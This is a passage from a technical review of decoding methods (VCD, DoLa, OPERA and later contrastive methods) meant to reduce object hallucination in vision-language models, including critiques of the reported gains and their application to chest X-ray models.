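For the effusion, the drops differ by 1.3 and the rival leads by 0.2, so any $\alpha$ above about 0.15 is enough to put the correct word ahead. For the nodule, the difference is −0.5, so a larger $\alpha$ only increases the lead of the wrong word, "normal". At $\alpha=3$, that lead would be 1.7.

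Faint findings may be especially vulnerable to this. A large effusion changes much of the picture, so noise removes a lot of the evidence for it. If the image encoder barely registers a small nodule, the score for "nodule" depends little on the image, so noise can't lower it much. Noise can also make clear lungs look less clear, which would lower the score for "normal". Leng and colleagues worked with photographs and did not test this.

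Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, derived the same condition and measured how often it holds. They showed models 2,000 photographs and had them choose an object from five options. In the main test, only one of the five was in the photograph. They compared how far noise lowered the score of the true object with how far it lowered the average score of the false ones. With LLaVA-1.5, the seven-billion-parameter general-purpose model used in most of these studies, VCD shifted the scores towards the true object in 41.6% of cases. It corrected 62 answers and made 100 correct answers wrong, so accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. Raising $\alpha$ to 3 lowered accuracy to 63.3%, as the formula predicts when most shifts favour the false objects.

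The result depends on the model. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the shift favoured the true object in 60.8% of cases, but accuracy fell by two points. The test covers only one token in a multiple-choice answer, so it does not show how often the condition holds while a model writes a description.

### The plausibility constraint

Step 3 in the list above keeps the subtraction from selecting a very improbable token. The scores of such tokens can differ a lot between the two predictions for no meaningful reason, and the subtraction can then give one of them the highest adjusted score. For example, suppose the token "banana" has a logit of −4.0 on the X-ray and −12.0 on the noisy copy. The model would not choose it with either image, yet its adjusted score is $2(-4)+12=4.0$, higher than the 3.5 for "effusion".

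The plausibility constraint, which Leng and colleagues took from Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues' work, keeps a token $w$ only if

$$p(w)\ge\beta\,\max_u p(u),$$

where $p$ is the model's ordinary probability given the real image. With their setting of $\beta=0.1$, a token survives if it is at least a tenth as probable as the leading one. In terms of logits, it must lie within $\ln(1/\beta)\approx 2.3$ of the highest. "Edema" leads at 2.2, so the cut-off is −0.1. "Effusion" stays in and "banana" drops out.

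The constraint also limits what VCD can correct. If the leading token has a probability above $1/(1+\beta)$, or about 91% when $\beta = 0.1$, no other token can reach a tenth of that probability. The leading token is then the only candidate left, and the model writes it regardless of the noisy image. VCD therefore cannot stop the model from writing a false finding to which it assigns a probability of 95%.

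VCD's scores depend considerably on how strict the constraint is. On the MME benchmark's four sets of questions about the existence, number, position and colour of objects, LLaVA-1.5 scored 565 out of 800 with ordinary sampling. VCD scored 577 with no constraint, 592 with $\beta=0.1$ and 635 with $\beta=0.5$. Changing $\alpha$ between 0.25 and 1 mattered much less, and scores stayed between 578 and 592.

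Sampling occasionally draws an improbable token, so discarding such tokens can reduce errors even without contrast. Chen and colleagues tested four contrastive methods and found that turning on this constraint reduced invented objects in descriptions for all four, even though each method's weakened prediction stayed the same. Some of the improvement that papers attribute to contrast may therefore come from the constraint.

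### VCD's results on photographs

Leng and colleagues' main benchmark was POPE, in which a model has to say whether a photograph contains a given object. Half of the objects are present. In the three settings, the absent objects are chosen at random, from those common in the collection, or from those that often appear with something in the picture (the "adversarial" setting). The test has 27,000 questions on photographs from three collections.

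VCD raised accuracy by up to 5.8 points and F1 by up to 7.4 points across three models. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5.

| Absent objects | Decoding | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Sampling | 83.3 | 92.1 | 72.8 | 81.3 |
| Random | VCD with sampling | 87.7 | 91.4 | 83.3 | 87.2 |
| Random | Greedy | 87.1 | 97.3 | 76.3 | 85.5 |
| Random | VCD with greedy | 88.5 | 91.8 | 84.6 | 88.0 |
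| Adversarial | Sampling | 79.0 | 83.1 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| Adversarial | VCD with sampling | 80.9 | 79.5 | 83.3 | 81.3 |

The main reported results for VCD compare it with sampling, which sometimes draws a wrong answer by chance. Greedy decoding avoids this without extra computation and provides most of the accuracy gain by itself. In the random setting, VCD adds 4.4 points to sampling and 1.4 to greedy decoding. The smaller gain is more relevant to radiology models, which usually decode greedily.

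In these rows, accuracy is higher because recall is higher, but the model also said yes to more objects that were not there. Because half the objects are absent, the rate of these false yes answers can be calculated from precision and recall. With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5's rate rose from about 2% of absent objects to nearly 8% when VCD was on. For InstructBLIP, another general-purpose VLM, VCD lowered the rate in the random setting from about 18% with sampling to 10%, with recall almost unchanged. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) disputes that contrastive decoding reduces invented objects at all.

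VCD raised InstructBLIP's score on the MME questions by 18%, from 380 to 448, and LLaVA-1.5's from 565 to 605. Qwen-VL's score rose from 587 to 597, which is less than the variation between runs. Leng and colleagues also had GPT-4V, a VLM from OpenAI, rate longer answers about 24 images on a ten-point scale. With VCD, the accuracy ratings rose for all three models, for example from 3.2 to 4.2 for LLaVA-1.5. Writing longer answers is closer to writing a report than answering yes-or-no questions is, but the sample was small and GPT-4V can make mistakes in its ratings.

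Later papers found that VCD had little effect on object hallucination in long descriptions. They used CHAIR, which compares the objects a model mentions with a list of those in the photograph. Its CHAIR$_S$ score is the percentage of descriptions with at least one invented object. For LLaVA-1.5, *ONLY* (2025) reports 55.0% without VCD and 54.4% with it, and *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* (2026) reports 20.4% and 20.3%. The two baselines are far apart, so the figures are only comparable within each paper. Both papers propose rival methods and may not have tuned VCD carefully.

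### DoLa: comparing late layers with early ones

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) addressed a different kind of hallucination, in which models that received only text made false statements about the world.

DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) favours tokens that become more probable in the later layers of a language model. A model processes its input through a stack of layers, 32 in LLaMA-7B, the smallest model Chuang and colleagues used in their main experiments. Each layer revises the list of numbers that represents each token, and the model normally computes logits only from the last layer's result. Applying the same calculation to an earlier layer's result gives the prediction the model would have made had it stopped there. In Chuang and colleagues' example, a question about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, presumably because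 it is a plausible kind of answer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in the later layers.

At each step, DoLa has to choose an earlier layer for the comparison. It computes the prediction $q_j$ of every second layer $j$ within a set range and selects the one that differs most from the final prediction $q_N$. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(q_N\,\|\,q_j)=\tfrac12\sum_w q_N(w)\ln\frac{q_N(w)}{r(w)}+\tfrac12\sum_w q_j(w)\ln\frac{q_j(w)}{r(w)},$$

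where $r$ is the average of the two predictions. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. If $M$ is the selected layer, the score of a token is

$$s_w=\ln\frac{q_N(w)}{q_M(w)}$$

for tokens that pass the plausibility constraint, again with a threshold of one tenth. All others are out.

Suppose the final layer gives "Seattle" 50% and "Olympia" 40%, and the selected earlier layer gives them 50% and 10%. "Seattle" scores $\ln 1=0$ and "Olympia" scores $\ln 4\approx1.4$, so the model writes "Olympia".

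DoLa relies on the constraint even more than VCD does. With $\alpha=1$, VCD doubles the original logit before subtracting the weaker one, while DoLa subtracts without doubling, so the model's original preference has less weight. A token that the final layer puts at 95% and the earlier layer at 90% scores only 0.05, while a token that rose from 0.1% to 1% scores 2.3. Without the constraint, DoLa would replace an almost certain token with a very unlikely one.

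Choosing a new layer at every step matters because predictions largely stop changing at different layers for different words. In LLaMA-7B, predictions for words such as "was" and "the" changed little after the middle layers, while those for names and dates were still changing near the end. When Chuang and colleagues chose the layer at random, the models mostly did worse on a test of factual text than they did with ordinary decoding.

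DoLa's range of layers also needs tuning. The upper layers worked best for short factual answers, and the lower ones for long passages and reasoning. Chuang and colleagues used validation data to choose between them, and anyone using DoLa for radiology would also have to choose. They also added a penalty for repeated words, because DoLa sometimes made models repeat earlier sentences.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers by 12 to 17 points in four sizes of LLaMA. For example, LLaMA-33B's answer about when to report a missing person changed from after 24 hours to immediately, which is correct. On reasoning, DoLa improved results on one test but slightly lowered LLaMA-7B's score on mathematics problems. In GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, DoLa lowered accuracy on factual news text from 41.0%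 to 22.2%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that small models do not store enough knowledge for their layers to differ usefully.

DoLa does not isolate the image's contribution to a prediction. In a VLM, the image tokens pass through the same layers as the text, so the early and late predictions both draw on the same X-ray. DoLa favors words that become more likely in the later layers. That increase could come from a detail in the image or equally from a language prior, in which case DoLa would strengthen the resulting error. Chuang and colleagues note that their method cannot correct misinformation that a model acquired in training.

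The DoLa paper contains no results on photographs. In *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024), LLaVA-1.5 was 87.9% accurate with DoLa in POPE's random setting, compared with 88.8% with greedy decoding. DoLa was about one point more accurate than greedy decoding in the other two settings.

### OPERA: penalizing reliance on a few words

OPERA is based on the model's attention. When a model processes a token, each layer combines information from the tokens before it. Attention weights determine how much each of them contributes. The model compares a query vector for the current token $i$ with a key vector for each available token $j$ and computes

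$$\omega_{i,j}=\text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt D}\right),$$

where $D$ is the length of the vectors. The weights for token $i$ add up to 1, so more attention to one token leaves less for the rest, including the image. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights.

The attention weights form a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can draw on. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) noticed in *OPERA* that some columns had high values over many rows, which means that one token after another relied heavily on the same earlier token. That earlier token was often a full stop or a quotation mark, which carries little meaning of its own.

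Huang and colleagues suggest that such "summary tokens" collect information from the preceding text, and that the model then relies on them and neglects the image tokens at the start of the input. After a sentence that mentions a road, for example, the model may mention cars because roads and cars often appear together.

OPERA reports that invented content often began within ten tokens of such a pattern. When descriptions of 5,000 photographs were divided at the summary tokens, the later parts contained more invented objects. This fits the paper's explanation but does not establish it, since any other problem that gets worse as a text grows longer would produce the same result.

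**The penalty.** OPERA looks at a window of recently generated tokens. It takes the largest attention weight across the heads, rescales the weights, and multiplies them by a factor $\sigma$ of 50, so that strong weights exceed 1 and weak ones fall below it. Then it multiplies the values down each column and keeps the largest product:

$$\phi=\max_{c}\prod_{i=c}^{t-1}\sigma\,\omega_{i,c}.$$

Suppose four tokens in a row each give a full stop an attention weight of 0.05. Scaling by 50 makes each value 2.5, and the product of the four is about 39. If one of the four weights were only 0.001, the product would be about 0.8. A high product therefore requires steady attention to the same token.

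OPERA runs a beam search with five partial sentences and considers the five most probable next tokens for each. It subtracts the penalty from the logits:

$$p(w)=\text{softmax}(z_t-\lambda\phi)_w,$$

where the weight $\lambda$ is 1 by default. Subtracting the same number from every logit would change nothing, but the penalty includes attention from the candidate token itself and so differs between candidates. Sentences that depend heavily on one earlier token accumulate penalties and tend to drop out of the search.

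OPERA's window leaves out the image and the prompt, so OPERA doesn't measure how much attention the image gets. It infers that the image is getting too little when attention concentrates on a few words of text.

The attention column can be detected only after several tokens, and by then every partial sentence may contain the same mistake. OPERA therefore records which token had the strongest column at each recent step. If the same token is recorded at least 15 times, OPERA rolls back to it, deletes everything after it, and chooses a different continuation. It can do this up to five times at the same place before going back one token further.

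In Huang and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, the penalty accounted for most of the reduction in CHAIR$_S$, which was 48.8% with ordinary beam search, 45.2% with the penalty alone and 44.6% with both parts of OPERA.

In their main experiment, they asked for detailed descriptions of 500 photographs. The table gives CHAIR$_S$ scores (lower is better) for descriptions of up to 512 tokens. MiniGPT-4 and Shikra are also general-purpose VLMs.

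| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.0 | 58.8 | 31.8 | 55.8 |
| Beam search | 48.8 | 55.6 | 30.6 | 50.4 |
| DoLa | 47.8 | 48.4 | 32.2 | 55.8 |
| OPERA | 44.6 | 46.4 | 26.2 | 36.2 |

OPERA had the lowest hallucination rate for every model. Compared with greedy decoding, it cut the rate by a third for Shikra but by only 0.4 points, or two descriptions out of 500, for LLaVA-1.5. DoLa clearly helped only InstructBLIP.

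With LLaVA-1.5, OPERA's improvement over greedy decoding was much larger when Huang and colleagues limited descriptions to 64 tokens, where the hallucination rate fell from 20.6% to 14.2%. This does not fit well with their claim that OPERA works best on long texts. OPERA also made descriptions slightly shorter. They attribute this to the removal of invented content, but a shorter text also has fewer chances of an error.

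OPERA added little to the gain from beam search on POPE, where answers are only a few words long. LLaVA-1.5's average F1 was 82.2 with greedy decoding, 84.9 with beam search and 85.4 with OPERA. OPERA's rollback needs at least 15 tokens of evidence, so it cannot occur in such short answers. OPERA is therefore poorly suited to yes-or-no questions about X-rays, though report generation would give it more opportunity to roll back.

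Huang and colleagues also describe errors that OPERA cannot fix. Sometimes the model's bias is so strong that no good alternative is among the candidates. In other cases the model misreads the image because of similar shapes or low resolution, and changing how it uses attention does not help. OPERA would likewise not help a model that cannot detect a faint nodule.

### Later corrections to attention

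AvisC, from *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (2024), is one of the newer methods that adjust the attention the image receives. A model can concentrate on a few image tokens while useful detail lies in others. AvisC identifies these over-attended "blind tokens", makes a second prediction based on them, and contrasts it with the ordinary one. In Chen and colleagues' test on LLaVA-1.5, AvisC shifted the scores towards the true object in 98.3% of cases, against 41.6% for VCD, and raised accuracy from 71.1% to 83.1%. Both methods subtract a weaker prediction from the ordinary one, so the choice of weaker prediction matters a great deal.

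Attn-Lens, from *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), targets attention in the model's middle layers. *Beyond Logits* (2026) applies the contrast to attention weights instead of logits.

### What the methods cost

Most of the computation in generating text is forward passes, in which the model processes its input to predict the next token. Greedy decoding needs one forward pass per token. VCD needs two, one with the original image and one with a distorted copy. DoLa needs one, but also computes logits from each earlier layer it considers. OPERA compares up to 25 candidates at each step, five tokens for each of five partial sentences, and regenerates part of the text after every rollback.

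Several papers measured how long these methods take on LLaVA-1.5. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) timed descriptions of 200 photographs. *ONLY* and *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* timed descriptions of up to 128 tokens. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) and *CAI* (2025) give the time per token. The table shows each method's time as a multiple of the time ordinary decoding takes.

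| Paper | VCD | DoLa | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* | 2.0 | 3.4 | 12.3 |
| *Rethinking Visual Neglect* | 1.9 | 1.1 | 15.7 |
| *ONLY* | 2.0 | – | 7.1 |
| *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* | 2.1 | – | 7.6 |
| *CAI* | 2.7 | – | 1.9 |

VCD takes about twice as long as ordinary decoding, as expected from its two forward passes. In the three papers that also report memory, it used 5% to 12% more than ordinary decoding.

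Measurements of DoLa's time and memory use conflict. Chuang and colleagues measured 1% to 8% more time on text models, and about 1% more peak memory for LLaMA-7B. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* reports similar figures, but *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* reports that DoLa takes more than three times as long as greedy decoding and uses 72% more memory. DoLa adds little computation in principle, so the gap probably reflects differences in software.

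OPERA is the slowest method in nearly every comparison, and it used 52% to 67% more memory. Its speed is also hard to predict. In *Rethinking Visual Neglect* it averaged 464 milliseconds per token with a standard deviation of 385, probably because only some texts trigger rollbacks. A lack of rollbacks may also explain the low time in *CAI*, which lists times next to accuracy on POPE. If it measured those times on POPE's short answers, OPERA would never have rolled back. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration* (2026) reports that OPERA takes up to four times as long as ordinary decoding, while Attn-Lens takes only 1.04 times as long.

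*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* reports that generating a description takes an average of 3.1 seconds with greedy decoding, 6.5 with VCD and 23.5 with OPERA. Even OPERA's delay is tolerable for a single patient, but at these speeds, generating findings for the 2,461 studies in MIMIC-CXR's test set would take about two hours with greedy decoding, four and a half with VCD and sixteen with OPERA.

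## Do the gains from contrastive decoding come from better use of the image?

Leng and colleagues attribute VCD's gains to a weaker language prior. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this explanation on everyday photographs and found that adjustments that don't use the image can produce similar gains.

Most of the tests use POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects or CHAIR's check for invented objects in descriptions.

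### Why VCD makes a model answer yes more often

Hao Yin, Guangzong Si and Zilei Wang argued against contrastive decoding in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (NeurIPS 2025). They ran LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding on several sets of POPE questions, in which half the objects are present. In one set, where the model answered yes too rarely, VCD raised the share of yes answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. In another, where the model already answered yes too often, VCD raised the share from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. These figures imply that false yes answers in the second set rose from 23% to 35% of absent objects.

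The noisy image explains the shift. The noise is meant to bring out invented objects, but LLaVA-1.5 mostly answered no when given the noisy photograph, probably because it could no longer make out the object. In one example, the model wrongly counted four uncut fruits. As Yin and colleagues added noise, its count fell to three, two and then zero. The noise hid fruit instead of exaggerating the error, and with VCD the model still counted four.

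The effect on a yes-or-no question follows from VCD's formula. Let $m$ be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" with the real image, and $m'$ the same difference with the noisy one. VCD changes the margin to

$$m+\alpha\,(m-m').$$

If noise moves the model towards no, $m'$ is lower than $m$ and VCD raises the margin, whether or not the object is there. Suppose an X-ray shows no effusion and the model correctly answers no, but only narrowly, with $m=-0.5$. If $m'=-1.5$ and $\alpha=1$, the new margin is $+0.5$, so VCD makes the model report an effusion that isn't there.

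Yin and colleagues built two sham methods to show that a higher score might not mean better use of the image. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 in POPE's random and adversarial settings, on photographs from the widely used COCO collection.

| Method | Accuracy, random | Yes answers, random | Accuracy, adversarial | Yes answers, adversarial |
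|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1 | 39.2 | 83.6 | 42.6 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 81.9 | 53.1 |
| Sham: added prompt | 87.6 | 40.2 | 83.7 | 44.0 |
| Sham: close calls become yes | 89.6 | 44.2 | 83.6 | 50.1 |

Similar scores don't prove that VCD works the same way as the shams, because two methods can reach the same accuracy by changing different answers. However, most of the answers VCD changed went from no to yes. VCD and the second sham also both failed on the set where the model already answered yes too often. The sham lowered accuracy on that set from 80.9% to 76.4%.

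Errors in POPE's labels also favour methods that answer yes more often. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled the 500 photographs in the most common version of the test. In 9.3% of the questions whose official answer was yes, the object was not in the picture, so a model that hallucinated it was marked correct. Only 1.7% of the official no answers were wrong. InternVL2.5-26B, which answered yes to 54% of questions, had the best average F1 of 17 models on the original labels but came tenth on the corrected ones.

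Whether a push towards yes helps depends on the model's existing bias. LLaVA-1.5 is biased towards no on most POPE sets, so VCD's push towards yes improves its scores. Other models are biased towards yes. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) describes this bias in many kinds of yes-or-no task, and notes that researchers have done little to establish its cause beyond suggesting unbalanced training data. In Wang and Li's tests on X-rays, LLaVA-NeXT answered yes to most questions about disease, so pushing it further towards yes would probably add false findings.

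### How the plausibility constraint imitates greedy decoding

The plausibility constraint, which discards tokens that the unmodified model finds improbable, explains much of VCD's gain over sampling. Yin and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA-1.5 is asked whether there is a cell phone in a photograph that has none. The model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would produce the wrong answer about one time in eleven. With the usual threshold, the constraint removes "yes" because it is less than a tenth as probable as "no". The model then always answers correctly, as it would with greedy decoding.

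Yin and colleagues next applied the constraint to ordinary sampling, without any contrast. On photographs from the GQA collection, it raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points across three models, while full VCD raised it by 1.3 to 2.8 points. The constraint's share of the gain ranged from about half to over nine-tenths, depending on the model and the type of question, although Yin and colleagues conclude that it accounts for nearly all of the gain.

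VCD's advantage often disappears when the baseline is greedy decoding. In Yin and colleagues' test, 21.6% of descriptions contained an invented object with greedy decoding, compared with 25.4% with VCD. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) also reports a worse CHAIR score for LLaVA-1.5 with VCD (54.6) than with greedy decoding (50.9). In the same comparison, Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) improved the score to 48.0. SID is a contrastive method that gets its weaker prediction by keeping only the image tokens that receive the least attention.

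*Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that greedy decoding had the lowest hallucination rate of the strategies it compared on a small Qwen2.5-VL model, though only by a small margin (34%, against 36% for plain sampling). Some papers still use sampling as the baseline. *RVSD* (2026), which proposes a newer decoding method, reports that VCD scored an average of 0.8 points higher than sampling on one model. A gain of that size could easily come from VCD's plausibility constraint rather than from better use of the image.

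Contrastive decoding can also keep a model from abstaining. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had nine models identify dishes in 2,424 photographs. With VCD, the models declined to answer in only 3 of 21,816 responses. This is unsurprising, since the prompt didn't offer that option, but even when the models were told they could abstain, the constraint removed the abstention token about two-thirds of the time. When the token remained, the subtraction often lowered its score relative to a specific answer, because models are more likely to abstain when the image is noisy. The same problem would arise in radiology with a poor X-ray, when declining to answer may be the right response.

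### Does the adjustment target the wrong answers?

Accuracy alone can't show whether VCD changes the answers that need changing. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues therefore measured the adjustment itself in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026). They put 9,000 POPE questions to LLaVA-1.5 and selected its "yes" answers, of which 3,453 were correct and 257 were hallucinations. A method that makes better use of the image should push the hallucinations towards "no" without doing the same to the correct answers.

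VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards yes, by an average of 3.32 in the margin, compared with 3.60 for correct answers. When Bendre and colleagues ranked the answers by how strongly VCD pushed them towards no, a randomly chosen hallucination ranked above a randomly chosen correct answer 52.3% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The model had the information it needed, since a simple classifier using only its internal state at layer 8 of 32 predicted whether the object was present with an AUROC of 0.96. When Bendre and colleagues used such a classifier to build an adjustment that targeted hallucinations, it scored 88.5% on the same ranking test. VCD's near-chance result therefore doesn't mean the test was too weak to detect a useful adjustment. VCD fails partly because the noisy image still contains much of the evidence about the object, so the subtraction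 cancels some of that evidence.

Next they replaced VCD's adjustment with a single number added to the margin of every question. The best number gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.0% for VCD. They chose that number on the same questions they used to measure accuracy, which gives it an unfair advantage. But using the average of VCD's adjustments for every question, which involves no such choice, still gave 86.5%. The variation in VCD's adjustments from question to question, which should carry the information about the image, therefore lowered accuracy.

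The evidence against SID is weaker. SID pushed correct answers towards yes by 3.11 and hallucinations by only 1.61, so it distinguished between them to some extent. Its accuracy was 0.4 points above greedy decoding. Even so, applying its average adjustment to every question did slightly better than SID itself.

Bendre and colleagues also had three models describe 500 photographs. The table shows the percentage of descriptions with at least one invented object.

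| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. For LLaVA-1.5, the researchers then replaced VCD's adjustments with random numbers of the same average size and spread, while keeping the constraint. The rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. Random numbers contain no information about the photograph, so the two-point gap between this result and the constraint alone is probably due to chance. VCD's rate is about four points higher than with the constraint alone, which suggests its contrast did some harm.

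A further analysis measured how the methods changed the scores of words for objects. In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, VCD had raised the scores of 66.5% of the invented objects and 61.1% of the real ones. These figures are biased upwards, because a word is more likely to appear in the text if VCD raised its score. Among the ten leading candidates at each step, whether or not the model chose them, VCD raised the scores of 49.7% of invented objects and 53.3% of real ones. SID did better on this wider set, raising the scores of 58.7% of real objects and lowering those of 61.2% of invented ones. That was the only one of nine combinations of model and method that clearly behaved as intended.

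### Some methods do favour the right object

Chen and colleagues designed *CONCOR*'s five-option questions to measure the adjustment without influence from the constraint, earlier text or a preference for yes. The four false options differ in how well they fit the scene. For a photograph with a backpack, they were a person (which often appears with the other objects in the picture), a dining table (which suits the scene), a zebra (which does not) and a sink (chosen at random).

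Their Contrastive Grounding Margin (CGM) compares how far the options' logits drop ($\Delta$) in the weaker prediction:

$$\text{CGM}=\Delta_{\text{true}}-\text{average of }\Delta_{\text{false}}.$$

If the true object's logit drops by 2.0 and the false objects' logits drop by an average of 0.5, the CGM is 1.5. A positive value means the contrast favours the true object over the average false one.

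The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5, which was 71.1% accurate without contrastive decoding. Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) gets its weaker prediction by telling the model that it is a "confused objects detector". AvisC gets its weaker prediction from image tokens that the model attends to too much.

| Method | Average CGM | Questions with positive CGM | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
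|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

These results contradict the claim that contrastive decoding as a whole fails to correct hallucinations. ICD and AvisC favoured the true object on nearly every question, and strengthening the contrast made them more accurate. SID corrected the most errors but also introduced many, and strengthening the contrast made it worse. AvisC and SID also raised accuracy in three other models. ICD was less consistent and lowered the accuracy of the larger InstructBLIP model from 21.8% to 12.8%.

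On POPE, separating the questions about present and absent objects reveals differences that accuracy hides.

| Method | Yes when the object is present | Yes when the object is absent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.36% | 8.11% | 83.12% |
| VCD | 76.64% | 10.36% | 83.14% |
| SID | 78.31% | 8.91% | 84.70% |
| ICD | 72.91% | 7.02% | 82.94% |
| AvisC | 76.02% | 7.04% | 84.49% |

VCD detected more of the objects present but also hallucinated more, and its accuracy stayed the same. AvisC detected more and hallucinated fewer. SID had the highest accuracy, even though it hallucinated more objects than the baseline.

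The evidence for AvisC still has a problem, because Chen and colleagues sampled the answers in both tests. A contrast can make sampling pick the top-ranked answer more often without changing which answer ranks first. Suppose the true object has a logit of 2.0 and a false one 1.0, and the weaker prediction gives both a logit of zero. With $\alpha=1$ the scores double to 4.0 and 2.0. The CGM is positive, and the chance of sampling the true object rises from 73% to 88%, but greedy decoding would have chosen it without the contrast. Some of AvisC's gain might come from this effect. Its 84.5% on POPE is also below the 85.5% that Yin and colleagues and Bendre and colleagues both measured for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding on COCO photographs.

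AvisC's advantage didn't carry over to free descriptions either. On AMBER, another photograph benchmark, the hallucination rate was 46.4% with ordinary sampling, 48.0% with AvisC, 40.2% with ICD and 39.0% with SID. Chen and colleagues traced part of the problem to the text the model had already written. When ordinary decoding continued a description that AvisC had begun, the hallucination rate in the continuation was two points higher than when ordinary decoding had written the whole description.

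Even a change in style can have this effect. In a test on 120 photographs, Chen and colleagues gave the model either a neutral opening or one full of adjectives and colours. Neither opening added any objects. Invented objects appeared in 20.0% of the continuations after the neutral opening and 31.7% after the descriptive one. The share of named objects that were invented hardly changed, at 23.7% and 24.1%. The model mentioned more objects after the descriptive opening, which gave it more chances to invent one.

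### Contrast as a diagnostic probe

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, used the contrast mainly to measure how much each word depends on the image. They ran the model once normally and once with the image's features set to zero, with the same preceding text, and compared the probabilities of each token:

$$\Delta_t(w)=\ln p(w\mid\text{image})-\ln p(w\mid\text{no image}).$$

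If "effusion" has a probability of 30% with the image and 10% without it, the score is $\ln 3\approx1.1$. A score near zero means that the language model would have been about as likely to write the word without the image.

In descriptions of 30 photographs, LLaVA-1.5's average score fell from 0.39 in the first half of the text to 0.07 in the second. This is consistent with the language prior gaining influence as a text gets longer. However, on 50 photographs, the score predicted which individual words CHAIR would mark as hallucinated only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.588 (chance is 0.5).

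Zhao and colleagues present this as better than entropy, which scored 0.380. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens. But a score that far below 0.5 is also informative, because reversing the ranking would raise it to 0.620 and make entropy the better predictor of the two. The low score also means that the model's probability tended to be more concentrated when it produced invented words than when it produced other words.

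Zhao and colleagues also used the score to penalize words that depend little on the image. Their method, SAFE, did much better than its rivals on a benchmark of 96 questions graded by a single GPT-based judge. When LLaVA-1.5 described images using SAFE, 53.0% of its descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 56.2% using beam search and 50.5% using OPERA. Zhao and colleagues warn that the benchmark gains do not justify using SAFE in medical diagnosis.

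### Controls for a fair test

A study of contrastive decoding should include greedy decoding as a baseline, even if the method uses sampling. Sampling with the plausibility constraint but without the contrast would show how much of any gain over ordinary sampling comes from removing improbable tokens.

For yes-or-no questions, researchers should report separately how often the model answers yes when a finding is present and when it is absent. The rate of yes answers when the finding is absent directly measures hallucinated findings. AUROC, calculated from the margin between the yes and no scores, would also help because it doesn't change when every margin shifts toward yes or no by the same amount.

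The last control is a sham adjustment, which for yes-or-no questions can be a constant shift towards one answer, with its size chosen on a separate set of questions. For reports, researchers can use random numbers with the same average and spread as the real adjustments, and repeat the test several times to measure chance variation. A method that does no better than its sham has not been shown to use the image.

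## What happens when decoding methods are applied to radiology models?

VCD, DoLa and OPERA have each improved some models on medical images and made others worse, and studies of the same model sometimes disagree about whether a method helps. Reported gains are more consistent for methods built for medicine, but some of these methods also give the model extra information, such as the output of a disease classifier, so the gains don't all come from a better way of choosing words.

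### VCD, DoLa and OPERA on medical questions

Kolli and colleagues compared the three methods with greedy decoding on two sets of questions. VQA-RAD has 451 test questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans. MIMIC-Diff-VQA has 13,121, drawn from MIMIC-CXR and focused on changes between successive chest X-rays. The overall score combines accuracy on closed questions (yes-or-no and multiple choice) with recall on open ones. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer.

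The table shows how each method changed the overall score. CheXagent is a chest X-ray model trained on MIMIC-CXR. The last column is VGS-Decoding, Kolli and colleagues' own method.

| Model | Test | Greedy score | VCD | DoLa | OPERA | VGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
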